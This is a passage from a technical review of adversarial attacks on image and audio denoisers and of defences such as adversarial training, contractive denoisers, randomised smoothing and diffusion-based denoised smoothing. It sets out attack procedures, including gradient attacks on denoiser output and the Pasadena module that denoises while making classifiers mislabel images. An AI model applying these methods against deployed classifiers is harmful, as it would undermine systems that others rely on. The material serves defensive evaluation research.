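Speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Bai and colleagues measure it by the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Guessing gives 50%. Their purifier adds noise that a network has partly tailored to the recording. It either adds this noise directly or mixes it in the way a diffusion model would. They compared it with plain Gaussian noise and with AudioPure, which adds Gaussian noise and removes it with a diffusion model. The attacks took 50 gradient steps, first against the verification system alone and then through the purifier.

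| Purifier | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | – |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| AudioPure | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Tailored noise, added directly | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Tailored noise, mixed in two steps | 4.1% | 9.4% |

All four look effective in the oblivious test. Once the attacker knows the purifier, two of them are close to guessing or worse.

The low figures in the last column should be read with caution, because Bai and colleagues describe no averaging over the noise. AudioPure's result is especially odd because it seems four times as robust to an informed attacker as plain Gaussian noise, although its output is almost as noisy (12.5 dB against 12.4 dB on a measure of distortion) and the two do equally well in the oblivious test. The denoising stage may give real protection that the oblivious test didn't reveal, or it may just obstruct the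 gradient. Testing AudioPure on the recordings optimised against plain noise would help to settle this, but the study doesn't report that test.

### Judging a claimed result

Carlini and colleagues publish a long checklist for evaluations and warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. For a denoiser in front of a classifier, these questions catch most of the problems described here:

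1. What may the attacker do and know? The claim should state the norm, the size limit, the pixel scale and anything kept secret.
2. Did the attack go through the denoiser? It should use the true gradient wherever one exists, and an approximation only for steps that have none.
3. Did the attack run long enough? Doubling the number of steps should not lower accuracy further. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps.
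4. If the defence is random, how many draws did each step average? The attack should also succeed when the evaluator fixes the noise. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and five draws, and acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower its scores.
5. Did the evaluators try different kinds of attack, including some without gradients and some transferred from another model? An image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each fool 40% of images may together fool 80%.
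6. Does accuracy fall to zero as the size limit grows? If it levels off above that, the attack is failing.
7. What is the comparison? It should include clean accuracy, the same classifier without the denoiser, and rival defences at the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for them.
8. Are the code and the trained model public? The researchers who examined the nine conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

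## Attacks on the denoiser's own output

An attacker can ignore the label and try to make the cleaned image as bad as possible. Let x be a clean image, y = x + v its noisy version and g the denoiser. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the noisy image that maximises the reconstruction error:

maximise ‖g(y + δ) − x‖², with δ within a size limit

Projected gradient descent works as before, with this error in place of the classifier's loss. The attacker needs the clean image to compute the error, which they have if they add the noise themselves.

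Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, ran five steps of this attack on greyscale photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 25. (Pixels run from 0 to 255 in this section unless stated otherwise.) The attack could change each pixel by up to about 3. On a picture of a house, the attacked image looked the same as the ordinary noisy one, but DnCNN's output was 1.51 dB worse, with heavier artefacts and altered texture. This was the largest loss in the set. The average over 12 images was 0.8 dB, or about 20% more squared error.

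The blind version of DnCNN lost 4.0 dB on average, which multiplies the squared error by 2.5. It estimates the noise level from the image, so an attacker can probably make that estimate too low. That would be consistent with the visible grain left in its output.

Ning and colleagues also tested DnCNN on images with random Gaussian noise at the same overall level as the attacked ones. DnCNN cleaned these images normally, though they give no figures for this test. The attack also had little effect when it started from a clean photograph, even when it changed each pixel by up to 40.

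### Why one attack works on several denoisers

Attack images made for one denoiser often degrade the output of others. The table shows the average PSNR loss on the same 12 photographs. DPIR runs a trained denoiser inside an iterative algorithm, and RDDCNN-B is another blind network.

| Denoiser | Attack made for DnCNN | Attack made for blind DnCNN |
|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 0.8 dB | – |
| FFDNet | 0.7 dB | none |
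| DPIR | 0.9 dB | 0.1 dB |
| Blind DnCNN | 0.7 dB | 4.0 dB |
| RDDCNN-B | – | 2.6 dB |

The attack made for DnCNN did about as much damage to the other denoisers as to DnCNN itself, but attacks on the blind network barely affected the denoisers designed for a known noise level (last column). Ning and colleagues conclude that current denoisers share almost the same set of adversarial images, which is a broader claim than these results support.

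BM3D, which involves no training, lost only 0.06 and 0.22 dB on two of the images made to attack DnCNN. The study included no attack designed against BM3D itself, so BM3D may have weaknesses of its own.

*Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, a 2024 follow-up by Ning, Sun and colleagues, used elimination to look for the reason attacks on one denoiser also work on others. Images made to attack DnCNN also worsened the output of SwinIR, a transformer, by 1.0 dB, which ruled out similar architecture. Attacks also transferred between a DnCNN trained on animals and another trained on landscapes, which ruled out similar training photographs. The remaining explanation was the Gaussian noise that all these networks train on.

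Their explanation starts from the L2 length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise in an image with n values is almost always close to σ√n. The training noise therefore lies on a thin shell. DnCNN trains on patches of 40 × 40 pixels. When it is trained at σ = 25, the noise level measured within a patch has a standard deviation of only 25/√3200 = 0.44, so about 95% of its training patches fall between 24.1 and 25.9. In the experiments, the most harmful perturbations pointed in roughly the same direction as the noise already in the image, which lengthens the noise and moves it off the shell. Other denoisers trained on the same shell should then fail in the same direction.

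Part of the loss may come from a familiar problem, noise stronger than the denoiser is set for. A perturbation that points exactly along the noise only makes the noise stronger. If the noise has σ = 25 and the perturbation adds 3, the result is ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 28, and a denoiser set for 25 leaves some of it behind. But this can't explain the whole loss, since blind DnCNN is trained on a wide range of noise levels and still lost 4.0 dB to an attack computed against it.

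The remedy in the follow-up also suggests that noise strength matters. Ning and colleagues drew several samples of Gaussian noise and kept the least probable one, which is always the one with the largest norm. Training DnCNN on equal parts of this noise and ordinary noise cut its loss under attack from 0.88 to 0.16 dB and lowered its normal score by 0.04 dB. With one part large-norm noise to two parts ordinary noise, the normal score didn't fall and the loss under attack was 0.37 dB. Training on a mix of noise at σ = 25 and σ = 26 worked equally well.

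These tests reused attack images made for the original DnCNN. They show that the retrained network resists those images, but an attacker who computes new ones against the retrained network might do much better.

### The zero-mean attack and hybrid training

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, added a condition to the attack: the changes must average zero over the image. Adding the same amount to every pixel raises the squared error, but it only makes the picture slightly brighter. Denoising research assumes that noise has a mean of zero, so a denoiser that leaves a brightness shift alone hasn't failed at its task. After each gradient step, the attack therefore does the following:

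1. Subtract the average of δ from every value of δ.
2. If the L2 length of δ exceeds the limit, scale δ down to fit.
3. Clip the attacked image to the permitted pixel range.

Yan and colleagues prove that the first two steps together find the closest perturbation that satisfies both conditions.

They also limited the total noise. For a total level of 15, for example, they combined Gaussian noise of σ = 8 with a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 7. A blind DnCNN scored 32.8 dB on 12 photographs with ordinary Gaussian noise of σ = 15, but only 26.3 dB under this attack. Without denoising, the attacked images would have scored about 27.6 dB if the perturbation was unrelated to the noise, or 24.6 dB if it pointed in the same direction. The denoiser therefore helped little and may have made the images worse.

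To make denoisers more robust, the researchers used hybrid adversarial training. If y′ is the attacked version of the noisy image y, the loss, apart from a constant factor, is:

loss = 1/(1 + α) · ‖g(y) − x‖² + α/(1 + α) · ‖g(y) − g(y′)‖²

The first term is the usual denoising error. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the ordinary and the attacked image. With α = 0 this is normal training, while with a very large α the network could keep the loss low by returning the same grey picture for every input. Yan and colleagues set α to 1 and computed each training attack in a single step.

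The table gives PSNR on 68 greyscale photographs. The attacks have a root-mean-square size of 7.

| Training | Gaussian noise, level 15 | Attack, level 15 | Gaussian noise, level 25 | Attack, level 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.68 dB | 26.08 dB | 29.16 dB | 23.12 dB |
| Attacked images only | 31.53 dB | 26.68 dB | 29.05 dB | 24.34 dB |
| Hybrid | 31.36 dB | 27.34 dB | 28.88 dB | 25.32 dB |

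Hybrid training raised the denoiser's score by 1.3 to 2.2 dB under attack and lowered it by about 0.3 dB on ordinary noise. The protection is only partial, since the attack still lowered the score by about 4 dB. The attack ran for only five steps, and a longer one could lower the score further.

The larger benefit was on real camera noise, which none of these denoisers had been trained on. On a set of smartphone photographs, hybrid training raised the score from 27.2 to 33.4 dB, compared with 33.5 dB for a network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs. On two other sets of camera images, it raised the score by 2.0 and 2.7 dB. For a defender who mainly faces sensor noise of an unknown kind, this benefit is a better reason to use the method than its resistance to attack.

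Networks for other kinds of restoration have similar weaknesses. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) attacked transformers that remove haze from photographs. Under attack, some outputs had a lower PSNR than the hazy originals. Gaussian noise did far less harm, even when its largest change to a pixel was bigger than the attack's. Fine-tuning the networks on attacked images made them more robust, and they performed only slightly worse on ordinary images.

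### Limiting how far the output can move

Another approach is to design a denoiser that can't amplify a change to its input. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, built one to satisfy, for any two images a and b:

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ < ‖a − b‖

Their network has 30 layers. Each one shrinks fine-detail wavelet coefficients and then applies filters, scaled so that the whole layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. Ordinary denoisers have no such limit. In the researchers' examples, mild JPEG compression visibly worsened the output of Restormer, a leading transformer, and storing colour at reduced resolution visibly worsened that of DnCNN. Many photographs go through both steps before they reach a classifier.

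The limit reduces quality somewhat. On 68 colour photographs at σ = 25, the new denoiser scored 29.8 dB, compared with 30.9 dB for Restormer and 30.7 dB for DnCNN. The best earlier denoiser with a comparable guarantee scored 27.5 dB.

With such a guarantee, if the classifier gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance ε of g(x), no perturbation of x shorter than ε could change the pipeline's answer. The autoencoders of Gu and Rigazio, by contrast, let attackers succeed with smaller perturbations.

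However, the limit doesn't prevent all damage. At σ = 25, the denoiser's typical error is about 8.3 per value. A perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 3 could raise this to 11.3, which would lower the PSNR from 29.8 to 27.1 dB. The proof as written also may not cover an attack on the denoiser's input. Each layer mixes its own input with the original noisy image, which the proof treats as fixed, but such an attack changes that image too.

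### A denoiser built to mislead the classifier

An attacker can also use the denoiser to fool the classifier. *Pasadena* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a denoising module that both improves a noisy picture and makes a classifier mislabel it. Like some ordinary denoisers, the module replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It sets some of the weights, mostly around edges, to mislead the classifier, and denoises normally elsewhere.

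Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-style photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 (pixels from 0 to 1). It fooled the classifier it was designed against every time, and the same output images fooled other classifiers 73% to 81% of the time. These figures come from a setting that favours the attack over picture quality. A gentler setting still fooled the original classifier 99% of the time and raised the structural similarity to the clean image from 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also suggest using the attack to stop automated systems from recognising the contents of people's photographs.

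A high PSNR and a clean-looking picture are no evidence that a denoiser supplied by someone else is safe. Anyone who installs one should also measure the accuracy of the whole pipeline on labelled images, with and without the denoiser. Even that test would miss a denoiser that causes harm only on selected inputs.

The demonstration doesn't show that a malicious download would be easy to make. The module used a classifier's gradients to compute new weights for every image, so a supplier would have to include a classifier or train a network to imitate this computation. The attack also succeeded on other classifiers, which suggests that the supplier wouldn't need the defender's exact model. Training a small denoiser such as DnCNN in-house avoids the risk and takes only hours.

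### From a worse picture to a wrong label

A blurred or distorted output can change the label the classifier assigns, especially if the classifier relies on the lost texture. But neither Ning and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues ran a classifier on the damaged images, so their results in decibels don't measure any loss of classification accuracy.

A rough comparison suggests that the effect on classification could be small. The zero-mean attack left blind DnCNN's output at 26.3 dB, or a typical error of about 12 per pixel. In tests by Wu and colleagues, random noise of σ = 15 without denoising lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for AlexNet and 3.8 points for VGG-16. If the leftover error acted like random noise, it would lower accuracy slightly less than that, but it isn't random and may do more harm. In one example from Yan and colleagues, noise remained on a roof and strange contours appeared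 in the sky.

The attack finds the directions in which the denoiser is most sensitive, but changes in these directions may not affect the classifier's output much. An attacker with access to both networks would do better to optimize for a wrong label directly, as Athalye and Carlini did. Attacking the denoiser's output makes more sense when the classifier is secret but the denoiser is a well-known public model, or when a person will also look at the denoised image, as in medical imaging.

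Picture quality and accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they did with both Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser and Cheng and colleagues' module.

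## Adding Gaussian noise on purpose, then removing it

A Gaussian denoiser does badly against adversarial perturbations partly because they don't resemble the noise in its training data. A defender can get round this by adding strong Gaussian noise to every input before denoising it. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, built a defence on this idea that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies an image as follows:

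1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, always with the same σ.
2. Denoise each copy with a convolutional network trained for that σ.
3. Classify each denoised copy with the unchanged target classifier.
4. Return the most common label, or no label if the vote is too close.

The denoiser's input now always contains the noise it was trained to remove, whatever the attacker did to the image. The defender also knows σ, so the pipeline doesn't need a noise detector. Grain already in the photograph barely changes the total noise level. With pixel values from 0 to 1, as throughout this section, grain with σ = 0.1 and added noise with σ = 0.25 give a combined σ of √(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.27.

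The denoiser doesn't have to remove the adversarial perturbation, and much of it may survive in every copy. The protection comes from the vote.

### The certified radius

Researchers call this kind of voting randomised smoothing, whether or not it uses a denoiser. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for it, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone.

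Let h be any function that turns an image into a label. In denoised smoothing, h(x) = f(g(x)), the denoiser g followed by the classifier f. Suppose that h gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The majority label is then A for every image within an L2 distance R of x, where:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the certified radius is R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.37.

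In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value. This loses little, because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up. The formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A):

| Share of noisy copies with the top label | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |
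| 99.9% | 0.77 | 1.55 |

Doubling σ doubles the radius only if the copies agree as often as before, and stronger noise makes them agree less. With σ = 0.5, 88% agreement gives the same radius as 99% agreement with σ = 0.25. The defender must therefore choose between high accuracy at small radii and some protection at larger ones.

### Why the guarantee holds for any classifier

The argument is simplest with two labels. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, its noisy copies form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. The defender knows only that h assigns label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, and wants to find how small that share could be in the shifted cloud.

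1. Imagine the classifier for which the share falls furthest. It labels a point A if the shift makes that point relatively less common, and gives the other label to points that become more common.
2. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is exp(δ · z/σ² + constant). This depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
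3. For the share in the original cloud to be p_A, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, which reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. That share is above one half, so A still wins, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.25 can't reduce A's share below 61%, but one of length 0.32 could reduce it to 50%.

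The worst case is a linear classifier, and the certified radius equals the distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) that Ford and colleagues used, with error rate μ = 1 − p_A. For a real network without smoothing, that distance is only an approximation, but for the majority vote it's a guaranteed minimum.

The actual distance to an error is often larger than an image's certified radius, R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using a version of projected gradient descent. The attack succeeded 17% of the time with perturbations of up to 1.5R and 53% of the time with perturbations of up to 2R. A stronger attack might succeed more often.

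### Why attacking the denoiser doesn't help

Athalye and Carlini broke the guided denoiser by following the gradient through it. That attack can't break the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any function h, including one with a badly flawed denoiser. If the denoiser fails on some noisy copies of an image and they get wrong labels, p_A falls, so the radius shrinks or the pipeline returns no certificate.

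The theorem doesn't involve gradients either, so a defence can't obtain a larger radius by masking them. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight in both networks. It also holds if the image is clipped, rounded or compressed after the noise is added, since these steps become part of h. The theorem would also cover the noise and bilateral filter of Stalder and colleagues if the final answer were a majority vote over many noisy copies.

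An attacker can still make the vote close inside the certified radius. The correct label would keep a narrow majority among all possible noisy copies, but a pipeline that samples only some of them would often decline to answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a defender worried about this could certify a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

The noise must also be random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes how an attacker with access to the defender's random number generator can change the distribution of the noise to make the certified radius too large or too small.

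### How many copies the vote needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify n new copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.
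4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, return no label.

Step 2 uses new copies because a label may have won the original count partly by luck, which would make its share look too high.

The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. If the true share is p, the probability that all n copies agree is pⁿ. The lower bound on p is the value at which this probability equals α, which is α^(1/n). With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.50, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375.

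| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Extra copies help most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If 99% of 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.55. If the true share is also 99%, more copies could not raise the radius above 0.58.

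Certification is slow. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, certifying each ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, without a denoiser. At that rate, certifying 50,000 photographs takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics card, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. Recent methods such as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) are designed to reduce this time.

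A defender who only needs a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph, labelled 65% correctly and gave no answer for 12%. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and gave no answer for 1%. It would have mislabelled most of the photographs it gave no answer for with 100 copies.

### Training the denoiser to keep the label

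The theorem applies to any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier usually gives noisy copies the right label. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues instead kept the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser for each σ. They used DnCNN on ImageNet, and also tried a wider DnCNN and MemNet, another convolutional denoiser, on CIFAR-10.

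They compared two losses. One is the usual squared pixel error. The other is the stability loss, which measures whether the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one:

stability loss = average of −log F(g(x + z))

Here z is the added noise, and F(g(x + z)) is the probability that the classifier assigns, after denoising, to the label it gave the clean image x. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The denoiser is trained through the fixed classifier. Liao and colleagues trained their guided denoiser the same way, but on attacked images instead of images with Gaussian noise. Training uses the classifier's own labels, so it needs no human labels, and using the true labels instead gave similar results.

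Training on the stability loss requires more computation than training on pixel error. On CIFAR-10, training DnCNN on pixel error took about 47 minutes on one graphics card, while training it from scratch on the stability loss took almost ten hours. For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues therefore trained on pixel error first, which took nearly nine hours on four cards, and then fine-tuned the network on the stability loss for another 36 to 42 hours.

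Denoisers trained or fine-tuned with the stability loss generally gave higher certified accuracy, but their pictures looked worse. On a photograph of an elephant with noise of σ = 1, for example, the fine-tuned denoiser left strange artefacts that the pixel-trained version did not. The stability loss doesn't penalise artefacts as long as the classifier still gives the right label. In one setting, however, training on pixel error gave higher certified accuracy at small radii. This was on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with no access to the classifier's internals.

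A defender who can't see inside the classifier can't compute the gradient for the stability loss. Salman and colleagues instead trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins. To protect ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they fine-tuned a denoiser using either ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, two smaller networks of the same family, and got about the same results with each. On CIFAR-10, one stand-in was enough if the denoiser had first trained on pixel error. A denoiser trained from scratch on the stability loss needed more stand-ins, and they used 14.

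### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images that the pipeline labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The tables show Salman and colleagues' results, with each pipeline's clean accuracy in brackets. "Classifier hidden" means they trained the denoiser without access to the target classifier's internals. The last column is for a classifier that uses no denoiser and was trained on noisy images using Cohen and colleagues' method.

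ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the classifier:

| L2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, classifier hidden | Denoiser, classifier known | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% (49%) | 48% (69%) | 50% (67%) | 62% (70%) |
| 0.5 | 4% (12%) | 31% (56%) | 33% (60%) | 52% (70%) |
| 0.75 | 2% (12%) | 19% (56%) | 20% (60%) | 45% (62%) |
| 1.0 | 0% (0%) | 12% (34%) | 14% (38%) | 39% (62%) |
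| 1.5 | 0% (0%) | 4% (30%) | 6% (38%) | 29% (50%) |

At a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raises certified accuracy from 4% to 31%, and access to the classifier adds only two points. Training the classifier on noise instead gives 52%. Cohen and colleagues' paper reports 49% for this setting, measured on 500 photographs, so the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The denoiser falls further behind at larger radii, with 14% against 39% at a radius of 1. Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, and DnCNN then removes more of the detail the classifier needs. A better denoiser should help, and later work replaced DnCNN with diffusion models.

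CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 as the classifier:

| L2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, classifier hidden | Denoiser, classifier known | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% (10%) | 45% (81%) | 56% (72%) | 59% (77%) |
| 0.5 | 3% (9%) | 20% (68%) | 41% (62%) | 45% (77%) |
| 0.75 | 0% (9%) | 15% (21%) | 28% (62%) | 31% (65%) |
| 1.0 | 0% (16%) | 13% (21%) | 19% (44%) | 21% (65%) |
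| 1.5 | 0% (16%) | 10% (16%) | 13% (44%) | 13% (45%) |

When the denoiser is trained with access to the classifier, denoising works nearly as well as training the classifier on noisy images. One likely reason is that Salman and colleagues were able to train these denoisers on the stability loss from the start. Access to the classifier also helps much more here than on ImageNet, doubling certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

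At radii of 0.75 and above, the certified accuracy for a hidden classifier is barely better than that of a pipeline that gives every image the same label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so such a pipeline would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. In the table, certified accuracy is 10% to 15%, with clean accuracy of only 16% to 21%.

Both tables also slightly overstate the method's performance, because each figure is for the best denoiser and σ at that radius. A defender has to pick one σ in advance, so no single pipeline achieves every figure in a column. However, Salman and colleagues used only 10,000 copies per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues, and more copies would raise some of their results.

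### Four commercial services

Customers of a commercial service normally cannot see its classifier. Salman and colleagues tested their defence on the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, taking the label with the highest confidence as each service's answer. They made 100 copies of each of 100 random ImageNet photographs, added noise with σ = 0.25 to each copy, denoised the copies and sent them to each service.

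Both the pixel-trained and the fine-tuned denoisers gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy copies without denoising them. The fine-tuned denoisers were generally better, even though they were trained only with ResNets as stand-ins. Hosseini and colleagues had to match their filter to the attacker's noise, but here the defender chooses the noise, and the result comes with a guarantee.

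The test used only 100 photographs, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. It also used only 100 noisy copies of each photograph, which meant no certified radius could exceed 0.375. Salman and colleagues chose 100 copies to limit the cost, since even this test required 10,000 queries to each service for every denoiser. When they used 1,000 copies on Azure, certified accuracy rose.

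Commercial services can also return several correct labels for the same image, such as "antelope" and "mammal". If small changes in the noise switch the top label between them, the vote splits and the radius shrinks.

The theorem also requires that the classifier's answer to a query not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million queries and another afterwards. It would receive a certificate that soon became false. A provider that updates its model could cause the same problem unintentionally, so a certificate applies only to the version of the model used to compute it.

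### Smoothing features instead of labels

Majority voting doesn't work for a system that writes a description of an image, because there is no fixed set of labels to count. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. These models use an encoder to turn an image into a list of features. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged, but put a small Gaussian denoiser in front of it and a second small network after it to refine the features. They then average the features over many noisy copies of the image.

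Their guarantee concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let c be the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After an attack of L2 length ε, the similarity between the averaged features and the clean ones is at least:

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

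This holds as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, an attack of length 0.25 cannot reduce the similarity below 0.48. For tasks that choose a label by cosine similarity, such a bound can lead to a guarantee on the label, but it doesn't directly guarantee anything about the text a language model writes.

### Limits of the guarantee

The certified radii are small. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 could change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255 can be 12 times as long as the radius at which the denoiser achieved 33%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most of the attacks that Athalye and Carlini used against the guided denoiser. It also doesn't usefully cover rotations or shifts, which change many pixels by large amounts.

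Higher resolution allows larger radii, but the increase overstates the gain in robustness. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the radius. But at the higher resolution, a visible change such as a brighter patch covers four times as many pixels, so its L2 length doubles too.

Clean accuracy also drops. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly without added noise, compared with 60% for the pipeline that achieves 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee depends on adding noise to every input, so clean images can't skip the denoiser as they can in a pipeline with a noise detector. Changing σ also means training another denoiser, as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) points out.

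The guarantee is statistical, so with α = 0.1%, each certification has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius that is too large. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Voráček and Hein built an artificial classifier that exploits this rounding to receive a certified radius of 1.26, even though there was an error at a distance of about 0.8. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the usual one. The correction adds almost no computation for images, so there is little reason to leave it out.

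A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes attacks that change an image by more than its certified radius to produce a version with a wrong label and a large certified radius of its own. The attacker optimises the perturbation over many noisy copies at once, so that the classifier gives most of them the wrong label.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that certificates can therefore give users a false sense of security. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

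A certificate is still useful if the defender can assume a limit ε on the length of the attack. If the image that arrives has a certified radius greater than ε, the original image would have received the same label. But the attack can also reduce the certified radius by up to ε, so the original image needs a radius of more than 2ε to be certain of passing this check. For an attack of length 0.5, that means a radius above 1, where the denoiser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was at most 14%.

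## Diffusion models as the Gaussian denoiser

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for every noise level. Diffusion models already contain a denoiser that covers all of them. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing it a little at a time, so its developers train a network on photographs with every amount of noise, from faint grain to noise that hides the picture completely. A defender can use this network alone and skip the image generation.

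Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built a denoised smoothing pipeline this way from public models, without training anything. Only the denoiser changes, so the same guarantee applies. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this section unless stated otherwise.)

### Matching the noise to a time step

A diffusion model numbers its noise levels with time steps t. At step t, its noisy images have this form:

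xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · z, with z ~ N(0, 1)

The factor αₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the picture fades as the noise grows. Randomised smoothing instead keeps the picture at full strength and produces x + σz. Multiplying x + σz by √αₜ gives the diffusion model's form exactly when:

σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

Each copy then goes through these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
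2. Find the time step t that satisfies the equation.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √αₜ.
4. Run the network once to get ẑ, its estimate of the noise z.
5. Subtract the estimated noise and undo the scaling, which gives x̂ = (x + σz) − σẑ.
6. Classify x̂.

Step 5 is the same subtraction that DnCNN performs. The scaling only puts the image into the form that the network saw in training.

The diffusion models used here expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5. The equation then gives αₜ = 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and the noisy image is multiplied by √0.8 ≈ 0.89. On one common schedule, αₜ reaches 0.8 a little under a third of the way through the time steps. To use a different σ, the defender looks up a different time step and keeps the same network.

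### One step or many

Generating an image can take hundreds of steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the program mixes this estimate with the current noisy image and fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image. Carlini and colleagues stop at the first estimate. It approximates the average of all plausible clean images, so it is blurry but mostly faithful.

Running all the denoising steps gives sharper images with invented detail. In examples with σ = 1, the result looked more like a real photograph but sometimes showed a different subject from the original, and the classifier labelled that subject instead. Carlini and colleagues argue that each addition of fresh noise destroys some information about the original image.

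The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. Another sampler tested adds no fresh noise and takes 18 steps, running the network 35 times per image. The table shows how many denoised CIFAR-10 images a Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer each labelled correctly.

| σ | Wide-ResNet, one step | Wide-ResNet, 18 steps | Transformer, one step | Transformer, 18 steps |
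|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
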